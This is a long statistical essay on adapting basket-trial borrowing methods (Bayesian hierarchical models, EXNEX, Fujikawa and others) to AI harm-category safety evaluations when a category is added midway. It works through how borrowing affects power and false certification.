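# Borrowing Evidence Across Harm Categories in AI Safety Evaluations, and What Happens When Categories Are Added Midway

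## Harm categories, safety verdicts and borrowing between groups

To evaluate an AI model's safety, an evaluator sends it prompts that invite harmful output and counts the harmful responses. Evaluators usually sort the prompts into harm categories, such as self-harm advice or help with weapons, because a model may refuse nearly everything in one category and much less in another. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test from the nonprofit association MLCommons, with 12 categories of 1,000 prompts each. MLCommons grades every model in each category and overall. The list of categories will grow, and a working group has already started on social bias.

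Evaluations can be much smaller than this, and evaluators can add a category midway. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on four harm categories with 200 prompts each, and during testing adds a fifth category with only 40 prompts available. The model gives two harmful responses in each of the first four categories, a rate of 1%, and none in the fifth. What can the evaluator justifiably infer about the fifth category from the results in the first four?

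The 800 earlier prompts are good evidence worth using if the model behaves much the same way in all five categories, but they will make the fifth category look safer than it is if safety training failed only in the fifth. Statisticians call it borrowing when data from other groups influence the estimate for one group. Most of what they know about it comes from drug trials.

### The test and its two errors

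A category's harm rate is the share of responses that are harmful under a stated prompt set and scoring rule. The prompt set and scoring rule matter because changing how testers elicit or score responses changes the rate even if the model stays the same (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). The evaluator must also choose a tolerance, the harm rate at or above which a category counts as unsafe. The example here uses 5%, only to keep the arithmetic easy.

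Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up the statistical test for a whole model, and the same test works for a single category. The null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at or above the tolerance. The evaluator rejects it only if the data would be surprising were it true, and rejecting it certifies the category, meaning that the evaluator declares its harm rate to be below the tolerance. There are two ways to go wrong:

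- False certification, the type I error, is certifying a category that is unsafe. Feng and colleagues put a fixed ceiling on its probability, since this is the mistake that can lead to the release of an unsafe model.
- The type II error is failing to certify a category that is safe. Power is the probability of avoiding this mistake, so a test with 80% power certifies a safe category four times in five.

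With 200 prompts, the test works well. An evaluator who certifies on four or fewer harmful responses will falsely certify a category with a harm rate of exactly 5% about 2.6% of the time, and will certify a category with a rate of 1% about 95% of the time. With 40 prompts, a category with a harm rate of 5% produces no harmful responses 13% of the time. An evaluator who wants to keep false certification under 5% therefore cannot certify the fifth category on its own data, even if all 40 responses are safe. Certifying it would take at least 59 prompts, all answered safely.

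Whether a sample of prompts is too small depends on the harm rate the evaluator will tolerate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 prompts without a harmful response to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, and 2,995 at a rate of 0.1%. Zero harmful responses in 520 prompts are compatible with a true rate of 0.57%. MLCommons reserves its top grade for models with at most 0.1% violating responses. By the same arithmetic, a category at exactly that rate would produce no violations in 1,000 prompts 37% of the time, so even 1,000 prompts is a small sample at that tolerance.

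All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce prompts in families of paraphrases. Kaur gives the standard correction for this. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the evaluator should divide the number of prompts by 1.9, so 40 prompts count as about 21 independent ones. Automatic judges also mislabel some responses. Feng and colleagues adjust the test for the judge's error rates, which they estimate from a small set of human labels.

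Many borrowing methods are Bayesian, and their verdicts take a slightly different form. According to *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of its draft guidance, a prior distribution describes what is known about a quantity (here, a harm rate) before the study, and the posterior distribution combines the prior with the study's data. The evaluator certifies a category if the posterior probability that its harm rate is below the tolerance exceeds a cut-off, say 0.95. With a flat prior, which treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, two harmful responses in 200 give a posterior probability of 0.998, which is enough to certify the category, while zero in 40 gives 0.88, which is too low.

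Statisticians calibrate the cut-off because a value of 0.95 does not by itself guarantee a 5% error rate. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* (Kaizer, Zabor and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for a target of 10%. The statistician simulates, for instance, 1,000 trials of a drug that does not work, computes the posterior probability in each, and sets the cut-off at the value that only 10% of the trials exceed. The statistician then simulates trials of a drug that does work to estimate the power at that cut-off. When groups borrow from each other, the results also depend on what the simulations assume about the other groups.

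### Basket trials and why they have small groups

FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) defines a basket trial as one that tests a single drug for multiple diseases, conditions or disease subtypes. Typically, the patients share a genetic mutation but have different cancers, and each cancer forms a basket. *Design and Analysis of Basket Clinical Trials* (Daniells, 2024) cites a review that counted one basket trial before 2009 and 49 by 2019, 47 of them in cancer.

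The baskets are small because the diseases are rare. VE-BASKET, a trial of the drug vemurafenib in cancers with a particular mutation, aimed for 13 patients per basket and ended with 7 to 27. Kaizer and colleagues report that three of its baskets never enrolled enough patients for even the first planned check on whether to stop. Several baskets in SUMMIT, a trial of the drug neratinib, had also missed their enrolment targets by the interim analysis. An investigator who analyses each basket alone cannot reach a formal verdict on diseases like these.

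Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024) observe in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* that a basket that opens midway is likely to be even smaller than the others because it has less time to recruit. The fifth harm category is in the same position, except that somebody can usually write more prompts, whereas there may not be enough patients with a rare cancer. Nineteen more prompts would have brought the fifth category to 59. Evaluators therefore have to weigh borrowing against writing more prompts, which takes little effort for some categories but more for others, such as weapons, where writing and scoring them may require experts.

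Basket trials borrow evidence between cancer types because the patients share a mutation. If the drug targets that mutation, patients with different cancers should respond at similar rates. In the strong form of this assumption, the cancer types, or baskets, are exchangeable, meaning that before the trial their labels give no indication of which has the higher response rate. Harm categories share a model, and probably much of its safety training, which is some reason to expect similar harm rates. This seems a weaker reason than a shared drug target, because a developer may have trained the model heavily against weapons requests and hardly at all against bad financial advice.

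### Separate, pooled and partly pooled analysis

*How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2026) describes a trade-off between analyzing small groups separately and pooling their data. Separate analysis has low power. Pooling all the data raises power but also makes it more likely that the drug will be declared effective in a disease where it isn't. Borrowing, or partial pooling, is the compromise. In dynamic borrowing, the analysis of each group relies more on data from the other groups when the results look similar and less when they look different.

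If the fifth category in the example instead produces four harmful responses in its 40 prompts, its rate is 10%, twice the tolerance. A separate analysis with the flat prior gives a posterior probability of 0.05 that the category is safe, so the evaluator withholds the certificate. A pooled analysis counts 12 harmful responses in 840 prompts, or 1.4%, which raises the posterior probability above 0.999. The evaluator then certifies all five categories, including the one with the bad result. Partial pooling gives a result between these two, using a formula that depends on the model.

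Daniells compares three analyses of four baskets of 12 patients, in which 1, 4, 8 and 10 patients responded. For the basket with 10 responders, the estimated response rate is 0.83 in a separate analysis, 0.73 in a Bayesian hierarchical model (the standard tool for partial pooling) and 0.48 in a pooled analysis. Borrowing lowers the estimate for this basket, which reduces statistical power. Pooling also raises the estimate for the basket with one responder from 0.08 to 0.48. VE-BASKET treated a response rate of 15% as a sign of inactivity, so by that standard pooling would turn a clear failure into a success, which is how borrowing can lead to false certification.

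Pooling is also familiar in AI evaluation. MLCommons computes its overall grade from the responses in all categories together. Twelve violations in 12,000 prompts are a rate of 0.1%, which gets the top overall grade even if all twelve fall in one category of 1,000 prompts and make its rate 1.2%. People would see the problem if they checked the separate grade for that category.

Trialists have been slow to adopt dynamic borrowing, despite a very large methodological literature. Sauer and colleagues cite a recent scoping review that found just 12 trials that used it between their arms.

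### Reading a trial result as a safety result

The two settings line up as follows.

| Basket trial | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Drug | Model |
| Disease (basket) | Harm category |
| Patient | Prompt |
| Response to the drug | Safe answer |
| Ineffective basket | Unsafe category |
| Declaring the drug effective | Certifying the category |

In a trial, a null basket is one where the drug does not work, so in a safety evaluation a null category is an unsafe one, not a harmless one. The global null is the scenario in which the drug fails in every basket or, for safety, every category is unsafe. In a mixed scenario, some groups meet the standard and others do not, as when four categories are safe and a newly added fifth is not.

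Some papers on AI evaluation reverse these labels. Kaur takes acceptable risk as the null hypothesis and calls a run with no harmful outputs a "null result". Clearing an unsafe category would then be a type II error. Either convention works, but anyone comparing error rates across papers should check which mistake each rate measures.

The two settings also differ in scale, which the table doesn't show. VE-BASKET had to distinguish a response rate of 15% from a target of 45%. The evaluator in the example has to distinguish 95% safe answers from 99%, and stricter tolerances make that gap even smaller. Error rates from simulated drug trials can show the direction of an effect, but an evaluator can't assume the same rates will apply.

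### Errors in one category and errors in the whole study

The per-category error rate is the probability of certifying one particular category when it is unsafe. The study-wide error rate, which trial statisticians call the family-wise error rate, is the probability of at least one false certification anywhere in the study. If *K* unsafe categories each have an error rate of α and the verdicts are independent, Daniells gives the study-wide rate as

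1 − (1 − α)^*K*.

With α at 5%, the study-wide error rate is 18.5% for four unsafe categories, 22.6% for five and 46% for twelve. Only unsafe categories count towards *K*, because nobody can falsely certify a safe one. If the fifth category is the only unsafe one, the study-wide rate is its own error rate. The formula fails once categories borrow from each other, because the verdicts then share responses and are no longer independent. Statisticians generally use simulation to estimate the rate in that case.

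Sauer and colleagues distinguish weak control of the study-wide error rate, which holds only under the global null, from strong control, which holds for every combination of effective and ineffective baskets. In a safety evaluation, weak control applies when a model is unsafe in every category, but it gives no guarantee for a model that is unsafe in only one.

Trial statisticians disagree about whether they need to control the study-wide error rate. Daniells reports that Howard and colleagues see no need to correct for multiple tests when baskets are analysed independently, while Cunanan and colleagues consider a correction appropriate because the baskets share a drug. In a safety evaluation, the answer seems to depend on how people use the verdicts. If an evaluator publishes five certificates and different customers rely on different ones, any false certificate can do damage, so the study-wide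 rate is the relevant number. If a developer releases a model only when all five categories pass, a wrong release requires every unsafe category to be falsely certified. This can't happen more often than false certification in any one of those categories, so the relevant number is the per-category rate in the worst mixed scenario.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody seems to have published a study that adds a harm category midway through an AI evaluation, lets it borrow from the others and counts the false certifications. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it comes in several kinds:

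- Mathematical results about borrowing apply to harm categories as much as to diseases, wherever their assumptions hold.
- In simulated trials the researchers choose the true response rates, so they can count errors exactly. Daniells and colleagues provide the main simulations of added baskets, and they find a substantial gain in power for the new basket together with a risk of more false positives. The rates they simulate are those of cancer drugs.
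- Real trials, VE-BASKET among them, show what investigators did when a group joined late. The true response rates remain unknown, so these trials cannot show how often a method errs.
- Statistical work on AI evaluations, such as that of Kaur and Feng and colleagues, has the right subject, but their basic tests judge one model or one category at a time, without borrowing.
- Published scores by category show how much harm rates differ within a single model. They bear on whether the categories are similar enough to borrow from each other, though a score is itself an estimate and may be wrong about the category it describes.

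## How the borrowing models work

The borrowing models differ mainly in how they determine the groups' similarity. Most derive from the Bayesian hierarchical model. Thall, Wathen and colleagues used it in *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes* (2003) to design a trial of the drug imatinib in ten subtypes of sarcoma, a rare cancer. Berry and colleagues applied it to basket trials in 2013.

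### The Bayesian hierarchical model

Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, write out Berry's model in a notation that carries over easily to harm categories. It has four parts:

1. The evaluator sends nₖ prompts in category k and counts yₖ harmful responses. If the true harm rate is pₖ, the count follows a binomial distribution, yₖ ~ Binomial(nₖ, pₖ), like the number of heads in nₖ tosses of a biased coin.
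2. The model works with the log-odds of the harm rate, θₖ = log(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 10% has −2.20 and a rate of 2% has −3.89. Rates have to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so a normal distribution can describe them.
3. The log-odds of all the categories come from one normal distribution, θₖ ~ Normal(μ, σ²). The mean μ is the log-odds of a typical category, and the spread σ describes how much the categories differ. Sharing one distribution is what makes the categories exchangeable.
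4. Nobody knows μ or σ, so both need priors. The prior for μ is usually a normal distribution with a large variance, centred on the log-odds of the response rate that marks a drug as inactive. For σ², Berry and colleagues used an inverse-gamma distribution, a choice that other statisticians have criticised.

Each category's data help estimate μ and σ, which affect the estimates for all the other categories. Thall and colleagues set their priors by deciding how strong this effect should be. Before any data came in, they assigned a probability of 0.45 to a given subtype having a response rate above 30%. Two responses in the first six patients with that subtype would raise this probability to 0.525. The same result in a different subtype would raise it about a quarter as much, to 0.47.

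Borrowing can help or hurt a group. In the sarcoma design, a subtype with no responses in its first eight patients would close if analysed alone, but it stays open under the hierarchical model if five other subtypes each have two responses in eight patients. A subtype with two responses in 22 patients would stay open on its own data, but it would close under the hierarchical model if the other subtypes were doing about as badly.

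The spread σ controls how much the categories borrow from each other. If σ is 0, all categories have the same harm rate and the analysis is pooled. As σ grows without limit, the analysis approaches a separate one for each category. Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, call σ² the shrinkage parameter because a small value shrinks the groups' estimates towards the common mean.

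Between the extremes, the estimate is a weighted average. Suppose that the evaluator knows μ and σ, and that a category's observed log-odds have a roughly normal error with standard deviation s. Then

estimated θₖ = w × μ + (1 − w) × (observed log-odds), where w = s² / (s² + σ²).

A category borrows more when it has few prompts of its own, which makes s large, and when the categories are similar, which makes σ small.

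### A worked example

Suppose the existing categories have a harm rate of 2%, and the new category has four harmful responses in 40 prompts. The cut-off is 0.95. The tolerance is 10%, instead of the 5% used earlier, so it equals the new category's observed rate.

The observed log-odds are −2.20, with standard error s = √(1/4 + 1/36) = 0.53. The existing categories give μ = −3.89. If σ is 0.5, the weight w on the existing categories is 0.53 and the estimate is −3.09, which is a harm rate of 4.4%. The posterior standard deviation is 0.36, which puts the tolerance almost two and a half standard deviations above the estimate. The probability that the category's harm rate is below the tolerance is therefore 0.99.

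| New category's data | σ | Estimated harm rate | Probability below 10% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 harmful in 40 | No borrowing | 10% | 0.50 | Not certified |
| 4 harmful in 40 | 0.5 | 4.4% | 0.99 | Certified |
| 4 harmful in 40 | 1.5 | 8.4% | 0.65 | Not certified |
| 40 harmful in 400 | 0.5 | 8.6% | 0.86 | Not certified |

With σ at 0.5, the evaluator certifies the new category even though one in ten of its 40 responses was harmful. This happens because σ = 0.5 implies that 95% of categories have harm rates between 0.8% and 5.2%, and that only about one in 3,000 reaches 10%. The evaluator is therefore almost certain that the category is safe before sending any prompts, and the 40 responses lower that probability only slightly. The category would still be certified with five harmful responses, a rate above the tolerance, but not with six.

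With σ at 1.5, 95% of categories fall between 0.1% and 28%, and 13% of all categories reach the tolerance. A bad result is then quite believable, and the existing categories get a weight of only 0.11. The verdict changes at a σ of about 0.65.

More prompts help, but slowly. With 400 prompts and σ at 0.5, the existing categories get a weight of only 0.10, but the probability is still 0.86. The larger sample narrows the posterior distribution, so even a small shift below the tolerance has a large effect on the probability. If the observed rate stayed at 10%, the evaluator would withhold the certificate only after about 145 prompts in the new category.

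The normal approximation has little effect on the results in this example. Exact binomial probabilities give an estimate of 3.6% for σ = 0.5, and a probability of 0.996. But the approximation fails when a category has no harmful responses, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. That result is common in safety testing, so a real analysis should work from the counts. The 0.50 from the separate analysis also depends on the choice of prior, since a flat prior on the harm rate gives 0.39 for the same data.

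Treating μ and σ as known is a more serious simplification. In the full model, the evaluator has to estimate both. The new category's bad result is evidence that categories differ, so it raises the estimate of σ, which reduces borrowing. The result also changes the estimates for the existing categories.

### Why the prior on σ matters

A handful of groups provides little information about σ. Chu and Yuan point out that σ describes differences between groups, so the unit of observation is the group, not the patient. A thousand prompts in each of four categories provide only four observations of how categories differ. Chu and Yuan cite simulations by Freidlin and Korn in which ten or fewer groups were too few to estimate σ well enough to borrow appropriately.

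The worked example has the same problem. Suppose four existing categories each had four harmful responses in 200 prompts. The value of σ that best fits all five results is about 0.55, but the results would be about half as probable with σ at 0 as at 0.55, and about 60% as probable with σ at 1. So the data hardly distinguish between values of σ that lead to opposite verdicts, and the verdict depends heavily on the prior.

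One common prior for σ is the half-normal, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. A half-normal with a small scale favours small values of σ and therefore more borrowing. With the same five results and a flat prior on μ, the posterior probability that the new category is below the tolerance comes out as follows:

| Prior on σ | Probability below 10% |
|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.25 | 0.99 |
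| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.89 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 0.83 |

An evaluator could therefore certify the category or not by choosing among these four priors, all of which would look reasonable in a protocol.

In *Variance prior specification for a basket trial design using Bayesian hierarchical modeling*, Cunanan, Iasonos and colleagues (2017) found much the same in simulated trials with five baskets of up to 20 patients each. The true spread between baskets, σ, ranged from 0, when the drug worked in all baskets or none, to 0.84. With an inverse-gamma prior that put most of its weight near zero, the average estimate of σ was 0.11 in every scenario. The trials still borrowed heavily when the baskets differed, which led to many false positives. Cunanan and colleagues recommend a uniform prior on σ with an upper limit above 1.

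Statisticians haven't settled on one prior. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, also warned against the inverse-gamma and suggested a uniform prior, or a half-t prior when there are few groups. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal with scale 1.

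One way to judge a prior like this is by how far apart it lets the groups be. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), a half-normal prior with scale 1 gives a 95% probability that a group lies within 2.18 of the mean. If a typical category has a harm rate of 2%, that allows rates from about 0.2% to 15%.

This may be too narrow for rare events. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) uses a scale of 1 only for rates between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, the scale is half the sampling standard deviation. If that means the standard deviation of a single observation on the log-odds scale, the rule gives a scale of 1 for a rate of 50% and about 3.6 for 2%. A prior that is cautious for cancer response rates could therefore lead to too much borrowing between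 harm categories.

### EXNEX

The hierarchical model makes every group exchangeable with all the others. Neuenschwander and colleagues relaxed this in 2016 with EXNEX, short for exchangeability–nonexchangeability. The counts and log-odds are the same as before, but each group's log-odds can now come from either of two distributions:

- with probability πₖ, θₖ ~ Normal(μ, σ²), and the group borrows from the others through μ and σ;
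- with probability 1 − πₖ, θₖ ~ Normal(mₖ, νₖ²), and the group stands alone.

The quantities μ and σ have priors, as in the hierarchical model. Daniells and colleagues, who use EXNEX for their simulations of added baskets, report that Neuenschwander and colleagues put a half-normal prior with scale 1 on σ and regarded it as rather conservative. The statistician fixes mₖ and νₖ² in advance from a plausible guess ρₖ at the group's rate:

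mₖ = log(ρₖ / (1 − ρₖ)) and νₖ² = 1/ρₖ + 1/(1 − ρₖ).

This variance corresponds to the information in a single patient or prompt, so the estimate for a group that doesn't borrow from others depends almost entirely on its own data.

The weight πₖ is usually 0.5, since trialists rarely know beforehand whether a group will resemble the others. They could put a prior on the weight instead, but Neuenschwander and colleagues proved that only the mean of that prior affects the results. A model can also have more than one exchangeable distribution. *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)* (Wojciekowski, 2026) gives the settings for a planned trial in four diseases. Two exchangeable distributions, with means centred on response rates of 10% and 30%, each had a weight of 0.25, and the independent part had a weight of 0.5.

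Wojciekowski also reproduces an EXNEX analysis of a trial of imatinib in ten sarcoma subtypes, in which 28 of 179 patients responded, or 16%. Two subtypes had no responses. The model estimates a response rate of 5% for the one with 13 patients and 13%, close to the overall rate, for the one with only two patients. For a subtype in which seven of 29 patients responded, or 24%, it estimates 21%.

The worked example shows how the mixture operates. Keep μ at −3.89 and σ at 0.5, set the weight at 0.5 and use 10% as the guess for the new category. Four harmful responses in 40 are about three times as likely under the independent part as under the exchangeable part. The probability that the category is exchangeable therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.23. If it is exchangeable, the probability that it is below the tolerance is 0.99, as before, and if it is independent, the probability is 0.50. The overall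 figure is

0.23 × 0.99 + 0.77 × 0.50 ≈ 0.62,

so the evaluator doesn't certify it. With these settings, the prior weight on exchangeability would have to be about 0.97 before four harmful responses in 40 earned a certificate.

If the evaluator lowers the guess ρₖ from 10% to 2%, νₖ² rises from 11 to 51 and the probability of being below the tolerance rises from 0.62 to 0.70. A vaguer prior for the independent part increases borrowing, even though it may seem more cautious. It spreads its probability over so many possible rates that it fits no particular result well, so the exchangeable part fits better by comparison.

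In their 2023 comparison, Daniells and colleagues argue that the data don't change the weights enough, so the model borrows too readily from baskets that differ. The example supports this to some extent, since the model gives the new category almost a one in four probability of being exchangeable with the others even though its observed rate is five times theirs. Daniells and colleagues' own version of EXNEX calculates each basket's weight from how similar its results are to those of the other baskets, and treats a basket as independent if it differs too much.

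### The Fujikawa design

Fujikawa and colleagues took a different approach in 2020. Their design has no μ or σ. It compares the groups in pairs and adds a fraction of each group's data to the others. In the notation of Sauer and colleagues, who use the design for their study of how to tune borrowing, the posterior distribution for group i is

pᵢ ~ Beta( Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ (aⱼ + rⱼ), Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ (bⱼ + nⱼ − rⱼ) ).

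A beta distribution describes an unknown rate between 0 and 1. In a safety evaluation, rⱼ would be the number of harmful responses in category j and nⱼ the number of prompts. The prior parameters aⱼ and bⱼ are both 1, which gives a flat prior. The sums run over all the groups, including group i itself, whose weight ωᵢᵢ is 1.

The statistician calculates the other weights in three steps. The first is to analyse each group alone, which gives each group a beta distribution. The second is to calculate the similarity of two groups as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions, a measure of how little the distributions overlap. The third is to raise the similarity to a power ε and set the result to zero unless it exceeds a threshold τ. A high ε or τ confines borrowing to groups with very similar results. Fujikawa and colleagues suggested ε = 2, τ of either 0 or 0.5, and a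 cut-off of 0.99.

The choice between those two thresholds matters a great deal because the similarity never reaches zero. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Basket Trial Design Using Local Power Prior*, note that it ranges from 0.307 to 1. With ε = 2 and τ = 0, even the least similar groups get a weight of 0.307², or about 0.09. Four existing categories of 200 prompts each would therefore lend the new category the equivalent of at least 75 prompts, nearly twice its own 40.

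If each existing category has four harmful responses, even this minimum weight gives a probability of about 0.96 that the new category is below the 10% tolerance. That is enough to certify the category at the example's cut-off of 0.95, but not at the 0.99 that Fujikawa and colleagues suggested. With τ at 0.5, the other suggested setting, the results are too dissimilar for any borrowing, and the probability is only 0.39.

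The design's posterior has a closed formula, so simulations run much faster than with the hierarchical model or EXNEX, which usually need lengthy random sampling. An evaluator can also see exactly how many prompts each category has borrowed.

Zhou and colleagues build on this by letting a statistician cap total borrowing at a chosen multiple of the group's own sample size. They suggest starting with a multiple of 1, which would let a category with 40 prompts borrow the equivalent of at most 40 more. The existing categories could then not outweigh the new one, however large they were. In the example, with a flat prior, this cap would keep the probability at or below about 0.85.

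Their design also blocks borrowing between groups whose observed rates differ by more than a threshold. They advise against thresholds below 10 percentage points, which makes sense for cancer response rates. In the example, a threshold that high would not block borrowing, because the rates are 2% and 10%.

### Calibrated models and averages over groupings

Chu and Yuan keep the hierarchical model but don't try to estimate σ. Their calibrated version calculates it from the data with a fixed formula,

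σ² = exp(a + b log T),

where T is the chi-squared statistic for homogeneity, which grows as the groups' results diverge. The statistician chooses a and b before the trial by simulation. The first step is to simulate trials in which the drug works in every group and find the median value of T. The second is to do the same for each possible number of ineffective groups and take the smallest of those medians. The formula must give a small σ² at the first value of T and a very large one at the second.

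For a trial in four cancers with 30 patients each, Chu and Yuan obtained a = −5.98 and b = 6.83. With these values, σ² rises from 1 when T is 2.4 to 80 when T is 4.6, so borrowing switches off fairly abruptly. It is also meant to switch off for every group when only one differs from the rest. Chu and Yuan think this strictness is necessary because any borrowing raises the type I error rate of an ineffective group. They accept that a trialist might relax the rule to tolerate one ineffective group in exchange for more power in the others. Relaxing it would be a mistake in an evaluation that has just added one doubtful category.

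The original calibration assumes baskets of equal size. In their 2023 comparison, Daniells and colleagues extend it to unequal sizes by simulating every arrangement of effective and ineffective baskets, because it matters whether the basket that differs from the rest is large or small. An evaluator who adds a category of 40 prompts to categories of 200 would need the extended version.

The remaining two models treat groups as either sharing a rate or not, with no degrees of similarity. In the multisource exchangeability model of Hobbs and Landin (2018), each pair of groups is either exchangeable or independent, and each possibility has a prior probability of 0.5. Five groups form ten pairs, which gives 1,024 possible configurations. The model averages each group's posterior over all the configurations, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Zhou and colleagues report that the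 exact calculation is feasible only for fewer than seven groups, and that larger trials need random sampling.

Bayesian model averaging instead combines results from every way of dividing the baskets into sets that share a response rate, as Psioda, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Bayesian adaptive basket trial design using model averaging*. Three baskets can be divided in five ways: all together, one of three possible pairs with the third basket apart, or all apart. For each division, the analysis pools the baskets within a set and keeps the sets separate. The final estimate is an average of these results, weighted by the posterior probability of each division. This suits a drug that works in some diseases and not in others, because the ordinary hierarchical model would pull all the estimates towards an average that describes none of them.

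The number of possible divisions grows quickly, from 15 for four baskets to 52 for five and 115,975 for ten, but closed formulas keep the calculation manageable. Psioda and colleagues make the prior probability of a division proportional to the number of distinct rates in it, raised to a power α. They recommend α = 2, which favours divisions with less borrowing. With five categories, the prior probability that a new category shares its rate with none of the others is then about 40%, close to the 50% that EXNEX usually assigns to a category having its own separate rate.

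No single model gives the best estimates in every situation. *Response Rate Estimation in Single-Stage Basket Trials* (Daletzakis, van den Bor and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on simulated trials with six groups of 10 to 100 patients. Berry's model had the smallest bias and the smallest average error when all the groups had the same response rate. When the rates varied more, its bias grew and no model was clearly best.

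Daletzakis and colleagues also found that flat priors pull low rates up towards 50%. When the true rate was 10% and the groups were small, the Fujikawa design was among the designs with a substantial upward bias. In a safety evaluation, this bias errs on the side of caution because it makes categories look more harmful than they are. But harm rates are often far below 10%, where the bias can be as large as the rate itself. For example, with a flat prior and no borrowing, a category with no harmful responses in 40 prompts gets an estimated harm rate of 2.4%.

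## What theory says about borrowing, added groups and false certification

An extra category can raise the risk of false certification in two ways. It adds another test, which is another chance to make a mistake. If the categories borrow from each other, it also changes the error rate of each test.

Adding unsafe categories raises the study-wide error rate, which is the chance of at least one false certificate. If each unsafe category independently has a 10% chance of passing, the study-wide rate is 34% with four unsafe categories and 41% with five. Each category's own error rate stays at 10%.

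Borrowing can do far more damage. In the worked example, with a tolerance of 10% and σ fixed at 0.5, the evaluator used the normal approximation and would certify the new category with up to five harmful responses in 40. A category with a true harm rate of exactly 10% produces five or fewer 79% of the time. Using exact binomial probabilities raises the limit to six harmful responses and the rate of false certification to 90%. If the evaluator analyses the category alone with a flat prior, it certifies the category only when there are no harmful responses, which happens 1.5% of the time.

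A model that learns σ from the data gives less extreme results. Suppose the four existing categories each had four harmful responses in 200, and σ has a half-normal prior with scale 1. By the normal approximation, the new category passes if it has three or fewer harmful responses, so a category with a true harmful-response rate of 10% passes 42% of the time.

The table gives the probability that the new category gets a certificate under each rule.

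| True harm rate | Separate analysis (limit 0) | σ learned (limit 3) | σ = 0.5, approximate (limit 5) | σ = 0.5, exact (limit 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 13% | 86% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 42% | 79% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 16% | 29% |

The top two rows show power, since those categories are safe, and the bottom two show false certification. Borrowing more than doubles the power for a category with a 2% harm rate. With σ fixed, it also has at least a 16% chance of certifying a category with twice the tolerated harm rate.

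The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple tests, doesn't solve this. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with five categories it would raise the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.99. With σ at 0.5, the new category would still pass on four or fewer harmful responses, and a category at 10% would pass 63% of the time. Under the separate analysis, the category could no longer pass at all, because even zero harmful responses in 40 give a probability of only 0.987.

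### Why borrowing gives no free power

It would be convenient if a well-designed method could keep the extra power and avoid the extra errors, for instance by borrowing only when the categories look similar. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that this is impossible under two conditions:

- The outside data are already in, so they are the same in every imagined repetition of the new study.
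- A uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning one test that has the highest power against every alternative among all tests with the same ceiling on type I error. This is true of a one-sided test of a single response rate or harm rate.

The proof treats the outside data as fixed. Any borrowing rule is then a list of results in the new data that lead to rejecting the null hypothesis, which makes it an ordinary test of the new data. No such test can have more power than the most powerful test with the same error rate.

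Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a planned trial in 40 children, after 12 of 40 adults responded to the same drug. The null hypothesis is a response rate of 20% or less. A separate analysis of the children's data rejects it if at least 13 children respond, which gives a type I error rate of 4.3%. A hierarchical model with a cut-off of 0.95 rejects it with only 12 responders, which raises the error rate to 8.8%. Raising the cut-off to 0.97 brings the error rate back to 4.3%, but the threshold is then 13 responders, so the test is the same as the separate analysis.

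The same happens with the 40 prompts. With σ at 0.5, the evaluator would have to raise the cut-off to about 0.99995 to ensure that only a category with no harmful responses would pass. The power for a category with a true harmful-response rate of 2% would then fall back to 45%.

The proof applies well to an added category, because the results for the older categories are often complete by then. If all the categories are still running, the older results are also random and the first condition fails. A similar limit still applies if the evaluator wants the error ceiling to hold whatever the harm rates in the other categories are. Borrowing can then make the test laxer in some cases only by making it stricter in others. For the most powerful tests, each further increase in the error rate adds less power than the one before, so this variation reduces power on average. There is a small exception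 because error rates for whole-number counts move in steps, and borrowing could use up some of the gap between 1.5% and a 5% ceiling.

Comparisons of power can hide this. In *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023), Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo recommend allowing the test without borrowing the same inflated type I error as the borrowing test before comparing their power. In the example, a separate test that tolerates six harmful responses has the same power and errors as the exact borrowing rule, so borrowing only raises the new category's limit from zero to six.

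Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think that investigators who trust the outside data can still borrow, but should give up strict control of type I error and say so. The investigators of TIGRIS, a sepsis trial, do this in *Bayesian methods*. They plan to use an earlier trial as an informative prior, acknowledge that the chance of a false positive will exceed 5%, and point out that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power from borrowing.

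### What changes when the study is judged as a whole

Sauer and colleagues show in an appendix to their study of how to tune borrowing that basket trials leave some room for gains, because no uniformly most powerful test exists for all the baskets together. Their counterexample has two baskets with normally distributed outcomes and a known variance. The null hypothesis is that the drug fails in both, and the alternative is that it works in at least one.

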